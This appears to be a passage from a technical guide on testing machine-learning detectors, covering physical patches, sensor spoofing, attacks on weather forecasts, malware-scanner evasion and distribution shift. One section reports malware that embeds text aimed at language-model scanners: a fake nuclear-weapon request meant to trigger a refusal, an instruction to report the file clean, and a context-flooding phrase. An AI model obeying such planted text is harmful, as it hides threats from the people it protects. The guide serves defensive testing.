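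The study left out attackers inside the computer network, partly because anyone who gets that far could do worse things than fool a detector. That reasoning is weak for a warning system, where an intruder who quietly changes a few readings may achieve more than one who shuts the system down, because the operators will keep relying on it.

### A vehicle seen every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also supposed that a moving vehicle managed to carry a patch that hid it in 99% of video frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which they thought was enough for a clever program to track it. They state in a note that the calculation assumes errors in different frames are uncorrelated.

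The detector finds the vehicle in an average of one frame in a hundred whether or not the frames are independent, but independence affects how those detections are spaced. If the frames are independent, the chance that the vehicle stays hidden for ten seconds, or 300 frames, is 0.99^300, about 5%, and the chance that it stays hidden for a minute is practically zero. But consecutive frames are a thirtieth of a second apart and show almost the same picture, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next.

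If the detector spots the vehicle in either all 30 frames of a given second or none of them, the average wait for a sighting is about 100 seconds instead of 3.3, and the chance of staying hidden for a full minute is 0.99^60, or 55%. If the patch either works or fails for the drone's entire pass, the vehicle has a 99% chance of staying hidden however long the pass lasts. A builder can find where a real attack falls between these extremes by recording attacked video and measuring how long the detector goes without a sighting.

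A system that acts on single sightings also acts on every false alarm that lasts one frame. Requiring several sightings in a row would remove most of these false alarms, but it would also make the hidden vehicle harder to detect.

### Hiding a sign and inventing one

RAND's team did not study fabricated detections, citing limited time and resources and its sponsor's preference. But the enemy in its scenario had a reason to cause them, since decoys would waste the time of the people who review detections. Later tests on cars suggest that fabricating detections may be easier than hiding real objects.

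Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four production cars that read road signs. The attacks use stickers to hide a sign from a detector, and the researchers designed the stickers using public models as stand-ins for the cars' own. They tried 30 combinations of attack, stand-in model, sign and car, three times each. Two combinations worked every time and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against models other than those used to design the attacks.

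That figure does not mean that an attacker has a one-in-fifteen chance on each try. Combinations that failed did so in all three runs, while an attacker could apparently rely on one that worked. An attacker who can rent the same car can search for a working combination in private and then needs only one attempt on the road. Both working combinations hid stop signs from the same car, and the team tested only at 5 mph in sunshine.

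The result also makes RAND's classifier test look like a poor guide to commercial products. In that test, an outsider did almost as much damage as an insider on CIFAR-10, but the stand-in model was very similar to the target and the attacker could change every pixel. Outsiders who used stickers against real cars usually failed.

Three of the four cars stored each sign they detected until they had driven past it, even if it had been out of view for a minute. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. A sticker with a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time has a 35% chance of hiding it all ten times. A fake sign with only a 10% chance of being detected each time has a 65% chance of being detected at least once.

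Wang and colleagues suggest that this memory may be a major reason why the attacks failed. Their results don't fit that explanation well, because the only car without the memory resisted every attack and the only car on which the stickers worked had it. But the arithmetic applies to any warning system that keeps an alarm active after a single detection, which makes events harder to hide and easier to fabricate.

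Fabrication succeeded much more often in a later test on commercial systems, though with different attacks. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes tests in which vehicles from two leading brands drove past altered signs, with ten runs per scenario. The vehicles displayed a false 5 km/h limit or children-crossing sign in 97% of the runs.

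Commercial drones that follow a target by camera have a similar weakness. In *FlyTrap* (2025), an umbrella with a computed pattern fooled three of them. A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten trials. Patterns computed on one of the other tracking models also had no effect, so success again depended on which model the attacker used as a stand-in for the drone's own. The effect weakened markedly only when the umbrella pointed about 30 degrees away from the drone.

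### False echoes

Lidar and radar send out a signal and measure what comes back, so an attacker can send false echoes without knowing anything about the learned model. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, was still hard to fool at first. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes attempts to make Baidu's Apollo driving software detect an obstacle that wasn't there by replaying a known laser attack. All of them failed because the false points were too few and too narrowly spread to resemble a car.

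Attackers' equipment has since improved. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated lidar attacks for testing detectors, cites experiments that injected thousands of points per frame, enough to form the shape of an object. The roadside attacker it simulates needs the lidar's scan pattern, which is public, but no access to the model. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked a moving robot equipped with lidar and disrupted its estimate of its own position during a long drive. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to cities and indoor spaces, where earlier attacks often failed because the surroundings offer many features to navigate by. It also detected the attack by comparing the lidar's position estimate with one from motion sensors. An attacker may not even need a laser, since flat mirrors were enough to create phantom obstacles or conceal real objects in the controlled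 experiments of *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025).

Attacks on car radar have the same range of aims. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, describes MadRadar, a system that estimates an unknown radar's settings in real time and can then add a false object, remove a real one or shift its position. Another scheme worked against commercial car radars from more than 100 metres away. Zhang and colleagues left radar transmitters to a separate study because using them requires precise tracking of the aircraft and exploits the radar itself, not the learned model. A builder should still include these transmitters, because a missed event does the same harm whether the attack exploits the model or the radar.

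A false reading must get through the rest of the system to cause an accident. *SoK* (2025) traces how attacks on sensors lead to accidents. Removing an object from the lidar data leads to a collision only if lidar dominates the sensor fusion and the attacker can keep interfering at short range.

All these tests involved cars, robots or drones, and in most of them the attacker was close to the sensor. An attacker can get as close to a stadium scanner, but not to a satellite. A mountain-top camera is in between, because few people pass it but its location is not secret.

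### What real attackers have tried

The clearest recent example is a malware script used against a target in Ukraine in 2026, in which the security company ESET found a fake request for help building a nuclear weapon. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, had put the request in a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the script. A language model scanning the file also processes the comment, and such models normally refuse these requests. ESET believes the group wanted the scanner to refuse and stop before it reached the malicious part. According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, the group usually targets transport and energy, and has passed access on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence.

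In a threat model, this attacker wants to hide something, controls the whole file, can send any number of files, and knows only that language models refuse certain requests. ESET describes the group's intent but does not report that any scanner stopped.

Other malware writers have also used text to interfere with AI analysis. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, reported spyware that opened with text about nuclear and biological weapons. ESET lists one software package that contained an instruction to report it as clean, and another that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to use up the amount of text a model can process. ESET sells malware protection and so has an interest in the subject, but its main advice, to check further when a scanner returns no result, is sound. If a warning system treats a refusal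 or a crash as "no event", an attacker can easily hide a real event by causing either one.

In a suspected case of fabrication, temperatures recorded at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris rose sharply on the evenings of 6 and 15 April 2026 and quickly fell again, DL News reported. New accounts on Polymarket, a betting site, won large bets on the city's weather on those days. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), total betting on each day's temperature was more than double the usual April volume. Météo-France, the national weather agency, inspected the station and filed a complaint for tampering. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) mentioned a hair dryer, a lighter and coincidence as possible explanations, and the police had not established the cause.

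As far as anyone has reported, no learned detector was involved, but the case matters to anyone who feeds such readings into a learned model, including developers of weather models. If Météo-France is right, the culprit needed only to reach the instrument, so keeping a model secret would not have prevented the tampering.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

Météo-France based its complaint on physical findings at the instrument as well as on the data, but nobody can inspect a satellite that way. RAND Europe's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), published for the British foreign ministry, examines how uncertainty about tampering could affect relations between states.

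RAND concludes from five scenarios that governments would struggle to tell a deliberate attack from the ordinary malfunction of a fragile model, and to establish who was responsible. Both difficulties make miscalculation more likely, and the spread of attack methods to non-state groups increases the number of suspects. Where conventional and nuclear forces share communications, an attack on the conventional forces could accidentally disrupt the nuclear ones. Even a belief that a country's systems are vulnerable could make its defence less credible.

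Scenarios can't show how likely any of this is, and these findings don't contradict the 2022 study, which tested whether attacks succeed. A failed attack can still cause a crisis if someone discovers it, as can a malfunction mistaken for an attack. The Atlantic Council study, which drew on interviews and a workshop, also found that foreign interference is hard to distinguish from system failure. Its assessment of the technology is less alarming. It argues that military AI creates no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability and that people remain the weakest element because they fall for phishing and manipulation. A threat model should therefore list the operators and their accounts among the points of access.

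RAND recommends fallback options, lines of communication with adversaries, and reviews after serious incidents. Reviewers will need evidence, so the builder should record what trace each attack in the threat model would leave. A thermometer that an attacker had heated would probably read higher than those nearby, and a printed patch would still be visible in the original image. Reviewers can check for these traces only if someone has stored the raw readings and images.

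## Testing the detector against deliberate attack

To check the limit on errors under attack, testers act as attackers and search for the permitted change that does the most harm. They start with an input the detector handles correctly, alter it within the agreed limit on changes, and see whether the detector now errs. Adding random noise or artificial cloud to the pictures is also worth doing, but it reveals little about what an opponent could achieve.

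### Searching for the worst change

Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, give the usual definition of a successful attack, which is an altered input x′ that the detector gets wrong and that is within a set distance ε of the original input x. The tester has to search all the inputs within that distance, and there are far too many to try one by one.

The shortcut is the *loss*, the number that training tries to make small. It is low when the model is confidently right and high when it is confidently wrong. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the loss. An attack holds the model fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. Both rely on the *gradient*, which for an attack is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each pixel or reading went up slightly. The search then runs as follows:

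1. Compute the gradient at the current input.
2. Move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If the altered input is now outside the limit, replace it with the nearest one inside. This step is called *projection*.
4. Repeat, often dozens of times, and keep the worst result.

When the limit applies to each value separately, one round is

x′ ← Π(x′ + α · sign(gradient)),

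where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which cuts any change larger than ε back to ε.

Attacking a linear detector, like the toy one described earlier, takes only one round. Suppose the detector has 10,000 inputs with weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and the attacker may change each input by up to 0.02. To hide an event, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises every input with a negative weight by 0.02. Each change lowers the score by 0.0002, so together they lower it by 2.0. Random changes of the same size typically shift the score by only 0.0002 × √10,000, or 0.02. An event that scored 1.5 above the threshold now scores 0.5 below it, and the system raises no alarm. For random changes to cause the same miss, they would have to shift the score by 75 times the typical amount, which in practice never happens.

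The form of the limit matters as much as its size. Suppose the attacker of the same detector could alter only a few inputs, but each by as much as 1. Each altered input could then move the score by 0.01, so altering about 150 of the 10,000 inputs would be enough to hide the event. Testers of image detectors often limit the change per pixel, while testers of file scanners tend to limit the number of altered bytes. A detector can do well under one kind of limit and badly under another, so the tester should take the limit from the threat model, not from the attack software's default.

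Real networks are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the input moves and the search has to take many small steps. It can still get stuck at a change that is not the worst one, so testers restart it from several points and try more than one method. A successful attack proves that the detector can fail on that input, but even a careful search can miss failures. The error rate measured under attack is therefore a minimum, and a better attack may raise it.

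Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients to harm a working system, because easier methods usually suffice. Testing with gradients is still worthwhile because it is an efficient way to find errors, and someone with patience and a lucky guess could find the same errors without gradients.

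### Fabricated storms in GenCast

One of the most detailed tests of this kind concerns GenCast, Google's machine-learning model for forecasting global weather. GenCast predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the previous two, then uses that prediction as input for the one after. It is a *diffusion model*, which means that it starts each prediction from random noise and removes the noise in steps (40 for GenCast). Different starting noise gives a somewhat different forecast, and the spread among several runs indicates how uncertain the forecast is.

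This design makes the model hard to attack. A gradient through all 40 steps takes too much computing, and a change that works for one random start may fail for the next. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, avoided both problems. They replaced the 40 steps with two, one from the noisier half of the process and one from the cleaner half, and drew new noise in each of 50 rounds of gradient step and projection, so that only changes that worked for many random starts would remain. They then ran the altered input through GenCast itself and took the median of five forecasts.

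They picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres, and a random moment in 2022 for each. They altered GenCast's input two days before that moment, in separate attempts to make it forecast extreme wind, heat and rain. To define "extreme", they measured how far each location's weather had departed from the seasonal norm in every year on record, and set a threshold that only the most unusual years would exceed.

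| | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise needed for an extreme forecast | about 0.08% | about 0.08% | under 0.05% |
| Average increase at the highest noise level tested, 0.25% | 30.7 m/s | 24.6°C | 221 mm in 12 hours |
| Attacks that an idealised variance test would catch | 3.07% | 2.96% | 0.20% |

The noise percentages are relative to the standard deviation of an error always present in the data. The wind figure is a 12-hour average and corresponds to 111 km/h, about the peak winds of a weak hurricane. Places far from the equator took slightly more noise but still stayed within the 0.25% limit on average.

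Imgrund and colleagues also tried to conceal three past disasters by altering the input two and a half days before each one peaked. Without the attack, GenCast correctly predicted heavy rain from Cyclone Amphan, which struck South Asia in 2020. With it, the rain disappeared from the target region, and the forecasts for the intervening hours showed the storm raining itself out over the sea. The attack on Hurricane Katrina (2005) moved the predicted landfall away from New Orleans. The attack on the European heatwave of 2006 went too far, producing a forecast of 5°C to 10°C around the North Sea. Any forecaster would question that in a heatwave, though an attacker could aim for ordinary summer temperatures instead. Three well-known disasters are too few to show how often concealment would work, whereas the tests at 100 random sites give much better evidence about fabrication.

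### What the noise budget measures

The attack by Imgrund and colleagues could alter every one of the more than five million values in GenCast's input. They write in their abstract that it changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements", which a reader would naturally take to mean one measurement in a thousand, but the percentage limits how large the alterations are.

Imgrund and colleagues limited the attacker's noise relative to the *background error*, the difference between a weather centre's short-range forecast of the present state of the atmosphere and its estimate of that state once new observations are in. They calculated the standard deviation of this error for each variable and allowed noise of up to 0.25% of that value. They also required the changes in each variable to average zero over the globe.

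If the background error of a temperature has a standard deviation of 1°C, added noise of 0.08% would be less than a thousandth of a degree. However, the paper also describes the percentage as an "increase in noise", which is a different quantity. Independent errors combine by their squares, so an attacker must add noise about 4% as large as the background error, or 0.04°C in this example, to raise the total noise by 0.08%. Both amounts would be hard to distinguish from ordinary errors, but anyone who wants to repeat the test, or to convert the budget into a number of compromised instruments, needs to know which one applies.

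The limit also applies to the globe as a whole, not to each grid point, so an attacker can make larger changes in a few places by making smaller ones elsewhere.

The comparison with a single satellite is an estimate. Roughly 100 weather satellites feed the European centre's system, so Imgrund and colleagues assumed that an average satellite accounts for about 1% of the observation error, and set their limit at 0.25% to be conservative. They did not test this by altering one satellite's readings and running them through a working forecast system.

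The variance test favoured the defender because it looked for a small excess of noise over a normal level that it assumed was known exactly. In practice, the normal level varies and nobody knows it that precisely. Even so, the test would have caught only about 3% of the wind and temperature attacks. It would have caught between 46% and more than 99.99% of attacks made with two older methods, which needed far more noise to reach the same result. The rate depended on the method and the variable. Other tests might catch more of the new attacks, since Imgrund and colleagues did not require their altered atmosphere to obey the laws of physics.

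### From the model's input to a real forecast

The attacker in this study had the complete model. This is plausible because the developers of many leading weather models publish them. Without a copy, an attacker would have to learn from the model's forecasts. If the system takes new input every 12 hours, a thousand attempts, which is very few for this kind of attack, would take 500 days. An attacker could also train an imitation of the model on published forecasts, but that would be slow too.

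A more serious limitation is that Imgrund and colleagues altered the finished grid, while a real attacker would control only some of the readings that go into it. Weather centres combine readings from satellites, balloons, aircraft and ground stations with their previous forecast to obtain a value for every grid point, a process called *data assimilation*. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their limit on the size of the change is strict enough to allow for this, but an attack's effect also depends on its pattern. In the linear example, a change of 0.02 per input moved the score by 2.0 when every sign was right, but by only about 0.02 when the signs were scrambled. Assimilation might blur an attacker's pattern in much the same way, but the study did not test whether it does. This obstacle may not last, because developers are building models that take raw observations directly. An attacker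 with a copy of such a model could compute the gradient all the way back to the instrument readings.

The attacker would also have to keep altering observations, because new ones keep arriving and each new forecast replaces the last. A false hurricane predicted for Thursday would still have to appear in Wednesday's forecast to cause a city to evacuate. Imgrund and colleagues think repeated changes could even help the attacker, since assimilation carries old errors forward and many small changes are harder to notice than one large one, but they did not test this either.

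The study provides strong evidence that someone who controls GenCast's input can manipulate its forecasts, but much weaker evidence that anyone could do so through a satellite today. The experiments do not fully support its recommendation to delay large-scale use of learned weather models unless the data sources can be fully trusted.

### Attacks on other forecast models

Other learned weather models share GenCast's weakness. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) describes attacks on the initial fields of several such models and concludes that the models are highly vulnerable. The dangers include false, erased and mistimed events. *FABLE* (Deng, Galib and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for keeping such attacks local and inconspicuous. It splits the weather data into coarse and fine patterns in space and time and limits the change to each, so that the altered input stays close to the original.

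An attacker's control over a forecast has limits. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) examines a chain of two programs, in which the learned model GraphCast predicts the weather and a second program picks out a tropical cyclone's track from the prediction. The attack could make a cyclone's track disappear, but it did not always produce the false track the attacker wanted. The researchers could find a false forecast that would make the second program draw that track, but they could not always get GraphCast to produce it. GraphCast computes 38 steps from only two input states, and there may be no permitted change to those states that leads to the false forecast. A tester who attacked only the tracking program would therefore have overestimated the danger.

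Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, found that standard attacks effectively steered cyclone tracks in a high-resolution version of GraphCast, but left unrealistic gradients in the temperature, pressure-height and wind fields. The forecasts were also blurrier than the model's normal output, which was already too smooth. A forecaster or an automatic check might notice these flaws, but it would be unwise to rely on this for long, because researchers are also developing ways to find realistic changes. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses GenCast to search for changes that could occur in a real atmosphere, rather than ones that only exploit a quirk of the model.

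### Testing the whole system

Cyclone warnings and virus scans both depend on more than one program. The best evidence on complete systems comes from malware detection, partly because researchers can run a whole detector on their own computers and attack it as often as they like.

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested how Gmail scans attachments. A quick check first compares each file with known malware. A learned model called Magika then identifies the file type so that the file can go to a scanner specialised in that type. Magika does not detect malware itself, but if it mistakes a malicious PDF for another file type, the PDF may go to a scanner that is poor at examining PDFs. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, from the beginning, middle and end, so an attacker can ignore the rest.

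The Magika model in Gmail was identical to a version Google had published, so the attackers had full knowledge of it. When the altered files did not have to open properly, changing five bytes fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 test files. When the files had to keep working, the attack needed 13 bytes to reach 90% on seven common formats, and with more bytes it always succeeded.

Those rates apply only to the file-type model. For Gmail as a whole, Nasr and colleagues report a single success, in which they sent a malicious PDF between two accounts they controlled, with Google's permission. They had to remove the file extension because other rules appeared to send any file named as a PDF to the PDF scanner, regardless of how Magika classified it. One delivered file shows that the attack could succeed, but not how often. A recipient might also hesitate to open a file without an extension. Google has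 since changed the deployed model, and the attack is unlikely to work now.

For *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026), Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues built a complete three-level detector in the laboratory, so they could measure rates for the whole system. They modelled it on what security companies disclose about their products. The detector compares a file with a list of known signatures, then uses a learned model to examine the file without running it. It runs doubtful files in an emulator, where another model classifies their behaviour. The team tested 37 configurations, attacking each with altered versions of 700 malware samples.

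The tests varied what the attacker knew about the signatures. In the standard configuration, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by someone unaware of them. They stopped about 25% when the attacker had obtained the list and avoided anything that would match it. Many antivirus products keep their signatures on the customer's computer, so the lower figure seems more realistic for planning.

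Configurations that performed almost equally well on ordinary files differed greatly under attack. The fastest one to train caught about 96% of ordinary malware and raised false alarms on about 1% of harmless files. It saved time by letting the middle level decide nearly every case, which left only a few for training the last level. Attackers who got past the middle level usually beat the whole system, because the last level stopped almost nothing. The standard configuration sent far more files to the emulator and was the most robust in almost every test, but it needed at least four seconds per file, about ten times as long as most of the others.

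Even failed attacks slowed the system, because the altered files were larger and more of them reached the slow final level. If a warning system must report within minutes, an attacker could delay its warnings just by flooding it with inputs that are hard to classify.

Ponte and colleagues acknowledge that their figures overstate the system's robustness. Their attackers developed attacks against the early levels and then tested them on the complete system. None of them adjusted an attack after seeing the final verdict, and none tried to fool the emulator. A real attacker with more time could do better.

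### Attacks spread over time

All of these tests treat an attack as a single event, but a warning system runs continuously and an attacker can try again. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026) proposes a way to plan, and therefore to test, an attack on a machine that moves between states. For example, a self-driving car may be keeping its lane, slowing down, overtaking or stopped. In each state, the attacker has some probability of forcing the action they want, and if they fail, the car does what it would have done anyway. Given these probabilities, standard planning methods find the best action for the attacker to attempt in each state.

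The best attack on a system in one state can depend on its weaknesses in another. An attacker who wants a cautious car to stop can just fake an obstacle, because the car will slow down and then halt. A car that tends to overtake will drive around the same obstacle, so the attacker has to fake a blockage across several lanes. Choi and colleagues call their work preliminary. They assume the probabilities and do not measure an attack on any real vehicle.

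The same reasoning applies to a warning system. Suppose a system is quiet, reviewing a signal or in alarm, and updates once a minute. During each quiet minute, an attacker has a 50% chance of triggering a review. The review lasts one minute, and the attacker has a 10% chance of turning it into an alarm before the system goes quiet again. A test that allowed one attempt at each stage would give a 5% chance of a false alarm. But each cycle of quiet and review takes three minutes on average, and one in ten ends in an alarm, so a persistent attacker would cause a false alarm after about half an hour on average.

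The calculation also helps the builder decide what to strengthen. Halving the attacker's chance of triggering a review raises the average wait from 30 minutes to 50. Halving the attacker's chance at the review stage instead raises it to 60. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent and that nobody becomes suspicious after nine baseless reviews in a row, so a test should record how the operators react as well as what the software does.

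### Tests that are too kind

A detector can pass an attack test because the attack was weak. Imgrund and colleagues found that neither of the two older methods could produce extreme wind or rain within the noise limit, so if they had used only those methods, they might have declared GenCast fairly safe. Small changes to the search also made the attack much weaker. A cruder approximation of the 40 steps reduced the attack on rainfall to about a third of its full effect, and using a simpler step schedule as well reduced it to less than a fifth. A tester should use several attacks and count an input as a failure if any of them succeeds, as Ponte and colleagues did. If one attack beats the detector on 30% of inputs and another beats it on a different 30%, the failure rate is 60%.

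Even a sound attack can miss a weakness if the detector's gradient is hidden. Suppose the builder of the linear detector rounds every input to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before weighting it. A very small change to an input now almost never alters the score, so the gradient is zero and the search has no direction to follow. The tester reports that no attack succeeded. But an attacker can ignore the rounding and choose the direction from the weights alone. A change of 0.02 pushes about 40% of the inputs over a rounding boundary, and each of those moves by a full 0.05. The score shifts by 10,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.01, or about 2.0, the same as without rounding, so the detector is still as vulnerable as it was.

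Random steps inside a detector can have a similar effect, as GenCast's did on the older attacks. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector should never do worse than an outsider or random guessing, so a result like that suggests a fault in the test.

Researchers most often overrate a defence by not testing it against an adaptive attack. They have been proposing defences for more than ten years, and according to Nasr and colleagues none has removed the underlying weakness. Nasr and colleagues first tried to protect Magika by retraining the model in private, so that attackers could practise only on the published version. The success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes dropped from 90% to 35%. But an attacker who knew about the retraining could train several models of their own and look for changes that fooled all of them, and the success rate then rose back towards that of an attack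 on the real model.

Next, the team kept secret which parts of a file the model reads. Attackers who trained up to about 4,000 models with different guesses got above 90% again, and they needed fewer models if they first sent in test files to narrow down the possibilities. The team then tried to make the published model's gradients as different as possible from the private model's. Attackers applied the same procedure to their own copies, and the protection weakened as the number of copies grew.

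The defence that Google finally adopted uses a secret key to scramble a file's bytes with light encryption before the model reads them. An attacker who knew the method but not the key, and who trained 512 substitute models, had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. RAND's researchers had found that scrambling pixels considerably reduced their image classifier's accuracy, but Nasr and colleagues report little loss from a single round of encryption. They suspect that file types differ so clearly that the model can still tell them apart, and they do not know whether the method would work for harder tasks. They do not claim to have solved the problem, since an attacker who stole the key or could make an enormous number of attempts might still get through. They aimed only to stop the file-type model from being the easiest part of Gmail to attack.

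The last common fault is testing at a single attack strength. In the linear example, a change of ε per input shifts the score by up to 100 × ε, so an attacker can hide an event once ε exceeds a hundredth of its margin above the threshold. If the weakest event has a margin of 0.5 and half of all events have margins below 1.0, a test at ε = 0.004 finds no misses, and a test at 0.01 finds that the detector misses half the events. Either result alone would mislead the buyer. A curve of the failure rate against attack strength shows where the detector starts to fail, and the buyer can compare that point with the attack strength the threat model allows.

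Nasr and colleagues drew such curves for versions of Magika trained on attacked files. Each version resisted attacks that changed up to about as many bytes as the attacks used in its training. Beyond that number, attacks soon succeeded almost every time. A developer who both trains and tests a model with five-byte changes will therefore get an excellent result, even though the model has almost no protection against an attacker who changes ten bytes.

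The curve can also reveal a faulty search for attacks. As the limit on changes grows, the failure rate must eventually reach 100%, since no detector can withstand unlimited changes. If the curve levels off before that, the search is missing attacks that exist, and the low failure rates it finds at small limits can't be trusted either.

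## Testing the detector on conditions it was not trained on

A detector can also fail without being attacked, for example after a camera is replaced, during a drought or when a hospital changes its routine. Attack tests are little help in estimating how often such changes cause errors. Engineers call a difference between the training data and the inputs a detector receives in use a *distribution shift*, and the right test for it depends on what has changed.

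### What can change

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and let y be 1 if an event is under way and 0 if not. The training data reflect how often events occur, p(y); what inputs look like with and without an event, p(x | y); and how probable an event is given an input, p(y | x).

New backgrounds and sensors change the distribution of inputs, p(x), but not the probability of a label given an input, p(y | x). A camera in a new valley photographs different trees and haze, but a smoke plume is just as good a sign of fire there. The detector can still make mistakes because these images are out-of-distribution.

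A different base rate changes p(y) but not p(x | y). For example, a drought brings more fires, but smoke looks the same, so moving the threshold is enough to correct for the new base rate, as in the dry season described earlier.

When the relation between signal and event changes, so does p(y | x), the probability of the event given the input. Suppose doctors order a certain blood test only for patients who worry them, and 30% of those patients have sepsis. If the hospital starts testing everybody with a fever, the share of tested patients with sepsis may drop to 5%. A model trained on the old records will still treat the test order as a strong warning sign. A new threshold won't fix this, because the model now ranks patients in the wrong order.

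The event itself may also be of a type missing from the training data, like the new North Korean missile in Falcone and colleagues' example.

These changes often occur together. If a smoke detector trained on Californian data is used in a region where farmers burn their stubble every autumn, the landscape is new, wildfires may be rarer, and smoke no longer implies a wildfire.

### Matching the test to the change

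The simplest test for new backgrounds and sensors is to hold back whole sites from training. If engineers split their photographs at random, pictures of one fire end up in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognizing the hillside rather than the smoke. A large collection may also contain few distinct scenes. *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Learning-Based Wildfire Prediction Models* (Ide and Yang, 2024) cites a smoke detector whose developers used many video frames from only 12 scenes, so the effective sample size may have been as small as 12.

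Testing on the most recent years of data, held back from training, shows how well the detector performs under gradual changes in the base rate or in the relation between signal and event. This test covers only changes that have already happened. If only the base rate changes, the builder can recalculate the precision at other base rates instead of running the test.

In *simulated degradation*, testers add fog, dirt, noise or gaps to stored inputs and increase the severity step by step. This lets them test the detector on sensor faults that nobody has recorded yet, but only on faults they think of.

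Testers can stage some rare events. They can light a controlled burn in front of a camera, send a colleague through a scanner with a dummy weapon, or replay a simulated earthquake. They can also leave one known kind of event out of the training data and see whether the detector catches it. This test takes little effort, but a new kind of event may differ more from the training data than any known kind does.

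In *silent running*, the new detector processes live inputs alongside the existing system and records its scores without showing them to the operators. The sensors, base rate and local habits are the real, current ones. Since nobody reacts to the scores, the detector can't influence the outcomes that the builder will later judge it by. The disadvantage is that silent running can take a long time. For the once-a-minute detector described earlier, a year would yield about five false alarms, enough for a rough estimate of their rate. But there is a 90% chance that no event would occur in that year, and then the builder would learn nothing about misses.

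### Noise and clouds in pictures of smoke

Ide and Yang give a detailed example of simulated degradation. Their procedure, WARP (Wildfire Adversarial Robustness Procedure), needs no access to a model's internals. They applied it to a *convolutional neural network* (CNN), which examines a picture through small filters that combine neighbouring pixels, and a *transformer*, which relates every part of the picture to every other part. They trained a small, fast version of each on 2,704 pictures, then tested both on 1,661 unedited pictures from a different collection, all of which contained smoke.

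The first test covers the whole picture with Gaussian noise, which is random variation that follows a bell curve:

x′ = (1 − a)x + aσr

Here a is the noise level, σ is the standard deviation of the picture's pixel values, and r is the random noise. The second test pastes a small picture of a cloud into the photograph at each of 625 positions in turn, giving more than a million trials per model.

| | CNN | Transformer |
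|---|---|---|
| Mean average precision without noise | 39.0% | 32.2% |
| Share of that precision lost at noise level 0.21 | 50.8% | 86.5% |
| Share lost at noise level 0.40 | 89.5% | 99.2% |
| Trials in which the model marked the pasted cloud as smoke | 32 | 98 |
| Pictures in which this happened at least once | 32 (1.9%) | 91 (5.5%) |

The abstract mentions losses of over 70% for the transformer, and at a noise level of 0.21 the loss was well above that. The same number appears in the results as the gap between the models, since 86.5 is about 70% more than 50.8. According to Ide and Yang, the noise at this level is barely visible and looks like a slight dimming. The formula dims the picture by 21% at this level, so the test can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the lost brightness.

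The two models also made different errors. In the examples shown, the CNN tended to miss smoke until it had turned clearly white, later in the fire, and the transformer began to report smoke in empty sky. The first error gives a dispatcher a late warning and the second a false alarm, but the precision score doesn't distinguish them. The score also depends on how exactly the model draws a box around the smoke, so some of the drop in score may come from badly placed boxes around fires that the model did find. Every test picture contained smoke, so the test doesn't measure how often the noise would cause a false alarm on an empty landscape, which is what a working camera nearly always photographs.

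The study is weak evidence that CNNs in general withstand noise better than transformers. It compared one trained model of each kind, and the transformer had ten times as many parameters to fit to the same few images. Ide and Yang suspect that the shortage of data explains the result, since studies with larger datasets found transformers more robust.

Even the transformer marked the pasted cloud as smoke in fewer than one trial in 10,000, mostly when the cloud was close to real smoke, so the counts in the table don't support the abstract's other claim, that both models generally struggled to tell the clouds from smoke. The paper also reports that a single cloud flipped about 50% of the CNN's smoke detections and 34% of the transformer's. By its own definitions, these flips occurred in pictures where the model had missed the smoke and then reported some after the cloud was added. The CNN's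 figure can't be an average over the whole test set, as the paper says it is, because the CNN had missed the smoke in only 165 of the 1,661 pictures, or 10%. Adding a cloud made the CNN lose smoke it had found in about nine trials in a million, and this never happened with the transformer.

Ide and Yang propose four additions to the training data: noisy pictures, pictures with pasted clouds, collages of smoky and smoke-free scenes, and pictures cut into quarters so that the smoke changes size and position. They say in the abstract that these improve precision and robustness, but they did not retrain either model to measure a gain and leave that to later work. Collages have some independent support, since they helped reduce false alarms in an earlier smoke detector. Tests of the gain should include kinds of degradation that were not in the training data.

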